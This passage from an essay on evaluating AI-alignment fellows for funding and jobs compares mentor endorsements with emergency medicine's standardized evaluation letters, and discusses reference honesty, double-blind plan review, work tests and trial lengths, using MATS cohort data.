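Over half of the students were therefore ranked in the top third. Ranks became less inflated between 2012 and 2017 but have improved little or not at all since. Programs also differ widely in how many students they rank in the top 10%. A quarter of programs put at most 10.7% there, and another quarter put at least 25.2%. A reader who knows a program's previous ranks can adjust for this.

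Writers inflate evaluations partly out of concern for the student. *A Comparison of Standardized Letters of Evaluation for Emergency Medicine Residency Applicants* cites a survey by Pelletier-Bui and colleagues, in which most writers did not strictly follow the guidelines because they feared that a weak evaluation could keep an applicant from getting a place. Hegarty and colleagues cite research that partly supports this fear. Students with lower ratings were more likely to end up without a place, though a low rating did not rule one out. Two small changes to the website also reduced leniency. Every score now starts at the midpoint, and writers see a warning when they select an extreme.

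The form saves readers time, and readers agree with each other more than when they read free-form letters. It is less clear whether the form predicts who will be a good doctor. Hegarty and colleagues, several of whom have studied the form for years, describe the published studies as few and small, with some unvalidated outcome measures. They also mention national data, presented at a conference in 2025, showing that the letters were clearly associated with residents' later ratings and with whether they completed their training. *From Evaluation to Elevation* (Bierowski, Tayyem and colleagues, 2026) connects parts of the letter to who later became chief resident. Senior doctors' opinions probably influence most of these outcomes, so some of the association may come from doctors sharing the same tastes.

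Standard questions do not guarantee fair answers either. *Ethnic and Racial Differences in Ratings* reports that students from groups underrepresented in medicine had slightly lower average rankings (2.42 versus 2.59 for other students). The difference accounted for about 1% of the variation, and the averages alone can't show how much of the difference was due to bias. Golden, Li and Stull (2023), in *The SLOE 2.0 becomes the subjective letter of evaluation*, objected that the 2022 version of the letter relied too much on subjective judgments that depend on the program where a student worked.

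An alignment fellowship could easily copy the fixed questions and the midpoint default, but not the record of past rankings, because most MATS mentors have only one or two fellows at a time. Mannix and colleagues found a median of 21 letters per program. Emergency doctors who write few letters also give higher ratings, and almost every alignment mentor would write few letters by that standard.

The fellowship would have to supply the comparison by printing the whole cohort's scores beside each fellow's. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 22% of fellows averaged 8 or more across the four headings in summer 2024 and 40% did in winter 2025–26, so an employer who sees an average of 8 needs to know which cohort it came from.

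### Two endorsements of Marta

A mentor doesn't need a form to write a more useful endorsement. Marta's mentor could send this:

> I strongly recommend Marta. She is one of the best fellows I have supervised, and she did excellent work on our monitoring project. She is bright, careful and a pleasure to work with. I am confident that she will make important contributions to AI safety.

He could also send this:

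> I supervised Marta and two other fellows for 12 weeks. I chose the project, met the three of them together for two hours a week, and read their code twice. I would rank her second of the five fellows I have supervised. The fellow I rank first proposed a better project than mine in the third week, but I never gave Marta the chance to do that. In week eight, the team was about to spend a month on larger experiments. Marta suspected that our monitor was reacting to how the sabotaged code was formatted. She removed the formatting quirk in an afternoon, and the detection rate fell sharply. Nobody else, including me, had suggested this. I have not seen her choose a research question or work for long without help. I also expect her proposed project to fail, because I think a better-trained small monitor would catch most of what she is looking for. She answered this objection well and designed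 an experiment that could show which of us is right. I would fund her for six months and ask her to run that experiment first. I work on control and want more people to work on it. Our joint paper is finished. I had no vacancy this year, so I could not have offered her a job.

Everything in the first version may be true, and "one of the best" is a fair description of someone who ranks second of five, but a reader might imagine second of thirty. The second version names the comparison group and explains what the person ranked above Marta did better. It also describes a choice Marta made, which the funder can check with either of her teammates.

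The limits are useful because the funder can act on them. If nobody has seen Marta work alone, the funder can ask her to find an adviser, or can pay for the first experiment before committing to the rest. The mentor also declares his interests, so the funder doesn't have to ask about them, which some funders would find too awkward.

The second version takes longer to write, and it could hurt Marta if the other applicants' mentors all send letters like the first. Readers who are used to unqualified praise may take an ordinary limit as a warning. Emergency doctors have the same problem with low rankings, which some readers treat as red flags. If the mentor lists limits for every fellow, he can reduce the risk by saying so.

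### Who should see it

A mentor who expects Marta to read his endorsement may leave out his doubts. But if she never sees it, she can't correct his mistakes. He may wrongly believe a teammate found the formatting quirk, or blame her for a delay caused by a broken computing cluster. In a field this small, he might repeat the mistake to every funder she approaches.

Confidentiality does not guarantee honesty either. The emergency doctors in Pelletier-Bui's survey worried about the student's career, and would have done so whether or not the student saw the letter.

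Before Marta names the mentor as a referee, he should tell her whether his endorsement will be strong, so that she can choose someone else if it won't be. He can then show her the factual part, including how he supervised her, what he saw her do, and what he stands to gain, so that she can correct it before he sends it. He can keep her ranking confidential, since it also reveals his opinion of other fellows.

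Before rejecting Marta because of a specific objection the mentor raised, the funder should ask Marta about it. She could ask, "How would you respond to someone who thinks better training would solve this?", which lets Marta answer the objection without being told who raised it. Marta may still guess the source, so the funder should tell the mentor beforehand that she might ask.

### Asking someone other than the mentor

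A double-blind review of research plans, like the one MATS used for extensions in summer 2025, keeps the mentor's reputation out of the judgment. It might take each reviewer half an hour per plan.

The results so far are not encouraging. MATS compared grades for research plans with mentors' ratings and found correlations of 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 the following winter. If reviewers noticed things that mentors missed, we would hope the grades predicted some other outcome, but they had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published. With about 100 fellows per cohort, a true correlation could easily be 0.2 higher or lower than measured, and the latest fellows had had little time to publish.

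A program could easily check whether the grades are reliable by having two people grade each plan separately. If they disagree as often as they agree, neither grade is worth much. The plan would also be better evidence about Marta if it described her own project instead of her mentor's.

A referee from outside the stream doesn't share the mentor's agenda or his errors, but may have lower standards. Gore, Hegarty and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation*, compared 3,526 letters from emergency doctors at hospitals with residency programs and 161 from doctors elsewhere. The doctors elsewhere gave the top rating for work ethic to 71% of students, compared with 50% at residency hospitals, and expected 51% to need minimal guidance, compared with 34%. Gore and colleagues did not check whether the two groups had seen equally good students, but an outside referee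 who has never supervised a fellow may still not know what a good one looks like. The funder will often learn more from an outside researcher who spends an hour reading Marta's work than from someone who knows her but has not read it.

A research manager is the third person to consider. Rocket and colleagues report that mentor Ethan Perez told MATS that the notes from research managers' weekly meetings provided "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" with fellows. A research manager who looks after a whole stream can also compare its fellows, and has less reason than the mentor to care about the agenda. But the manager may not be able to judge the research, and works for a program that benefits when its fellows find jobs.

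Using managers as referees would give fellows another reason to hide problems from them. MATS already tries to separate wellbeing support from evaluation for this reason. An employer should therefore contact a manager only with the fellow's consent, and ask mainly about facts, such as who did which part of the project.

### Work tests

A work test gives every candidate the same problem, so a candidate's mentor can't help or hurt them. It takes a few hours of each candidate's time, plus the time to design and grade it. Paying candidates makes it easier for those who need the money to take part.

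What such a test predicts depends heavily on its content. According to MATS, applicants' scores on its commercial programming test predicted whether they got in, but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. This may be partly because most people who got in had good scores. The program's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

For summer 2026, MATS also offered a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Streams ranked 47% of those in the top tier as candidates they might take, compared with 12% of those in the lowest. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. But the streams apparently knew the results when they ranked people, so the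 test may have influenced their choices without measuring taste. MATS has not yet published mentors' ratings of this cohort.

The scores were almost unrelated to MATS's main application score, so the test at least added something new. But it was easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and it may have missed others. The flagged group's average score was almost the same as the top tier's. An employer can watch candidates work, or let them use AI and then ask them to defend their choices in a conversation.

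Applicants can also do well on one test of research skills and poorly on another. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their joint MATS stream a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between scores on this task and the main application score, among 87 people who had done well enough to be invited. An employer should use a task from the job itself, since a good result on someone else's test may not carry over to that job.

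### Four weeks or a year

The employers MATS interviewed disagreed about how long they need to observe a candidate. Some suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. The shorter length alone would only triple the number, so the trials would also have to use less supervision per person or include less research. Others wanted longer observation because they often found three months too short to judge independence.

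Both groups can be right, because they are trying to observe different things. Suppose an employer has 24 weeks of a supervisor's time and can watch one candidate at a time. She can try six people for four weeks each, or two people for twelve. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the best of two. The employer can't identify the best person perfectly, so her expected gain from each option is its figure multiplied by the correlation between what she sees and real ability.

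The longer trials would be better only if their correlation were about 2.25 times as high. This is impossible if the only problem with short trials is random noise, because tripling the observation time multiplies the correlation by at most √3, or about 1.73. Four-week trials are therefore the better choice for qualities that show up every week, such as speed and clear communication.

Independence may not show up at all in four weeks, because a candidate with an assigned task might never have to choose or abandon a direction. If the correlation with independence were 0.1 after four weeks and 0.4 after twelve, the two long trials would have the higher expected gain (0.23 compared with 0.13).

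More time doesn't improve an endorsement if the supervision stays the same. If Marta's mentor had kept choosing her next step for nine months, he still wouldn't know whether she could choose it herself. A six-month extension costs about as much as the grant she wants, so as a test it is only worth the money if he lets her make those choices. A program could learn something sooner by letting fellows spend the last two weeks on a question of their own. Neel Nanda's MATS applicants already do a two-week research sprint before he chooses his fellows, but they work in pairs, so he still has to work out who did what.

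Long trials can also exclude people whose job, child or restrictive visa keeps them from moving to another city for a month with no guarantee of a job afterward. An employer can use short tests to choose a few people for a longer trial, then use a fixed-term contract to observe what the trial could not show.

### A funder with one hour

1. Spend 10 minutes on the proposal before reading the endorsement, and write down how likely the applicant is to succeed.
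2. Spend 15 minutes on something she did without her mentor's direction. For Marta, this would be the page about the experiment he disagreed with.
3. Call the mentor for 20 minutes. Ask how he supervised her, what he saw her decide, where she ranks among how many fellows, and what he would gain from the grant. Then ask for the best reason to reject her.
4. Spend 10 minutes asking the applicant about that reason, and about what result would make her give up the project.
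5. Use the last 5 minutes to revise the first estimate and decide. Keep a note of what the mentor predicted, so that his next endorsement is easier to interpret.

If the mentor can't be reached, the funder should read more of the applicant's work instead of guessing what he would have said.

### An employer with a month

1. In the first week, give every candidate on the shortlist the same paid task of a few hours, and have someone grade it without seeing names. Send all the referees the same questions.
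2. Choose two candidates for a paid trial, using the task results and what the referees saw.
3. In the second and third weeks, give them real work from the team, with normal supervision.
4. In the fourth week, let each of them choose the next step, and don't help unless they ask. Have them defend the choice to someone who hasn't supervised them.
5. If their work is good but their independence is still unclear, offer a fixed-term contract with a project they have to scope themselves.

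The reference from Marta's mentor left her with a 35% to 40% chance of being capable, short of the 50% needed for a trial. Passing the task could raise her chance to 50%, but only if capable people pass it at least 1.5 to 1.9 times as often as others.

### An applicant with no known mentor

An applicant whom nobody in the field knows starts at a disadvantage. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization, but only 7.2% of the others. Applicants with such referees have often already worked in the field, which explains some of the gap. But in MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors of 86 fellows from the previous cohort rated those with such referees only slightly higher than the others (7.65 compared with 7.31). Having such a referee didn't help predict these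 ratings once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores. Fellows without one may have had to be better in other ways to get in, so this comparison probably understates what having such a referee indicates about applicants in general.

The funder should start from the same estimate she would use for anyone with similar work, and should not adjust it because the endorsement is missing. She can spend the 20 minutes set aside for the call reviewing more of the applicant's work or talking to whoever knows it best, even if that person is a former manager at a software company. If she is still undecided, she can pay for six weeks of work on one well-defined question and read the result herself.

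The employer should keep a few places on the shortlist for people whose public work is good but whose referees she has never heard of. If she shortlists only people with familiar referees, grading the tasks without names comes too late to help anyone else. The task and trial themselves need no changes, since neither depends on who trained the candidate.
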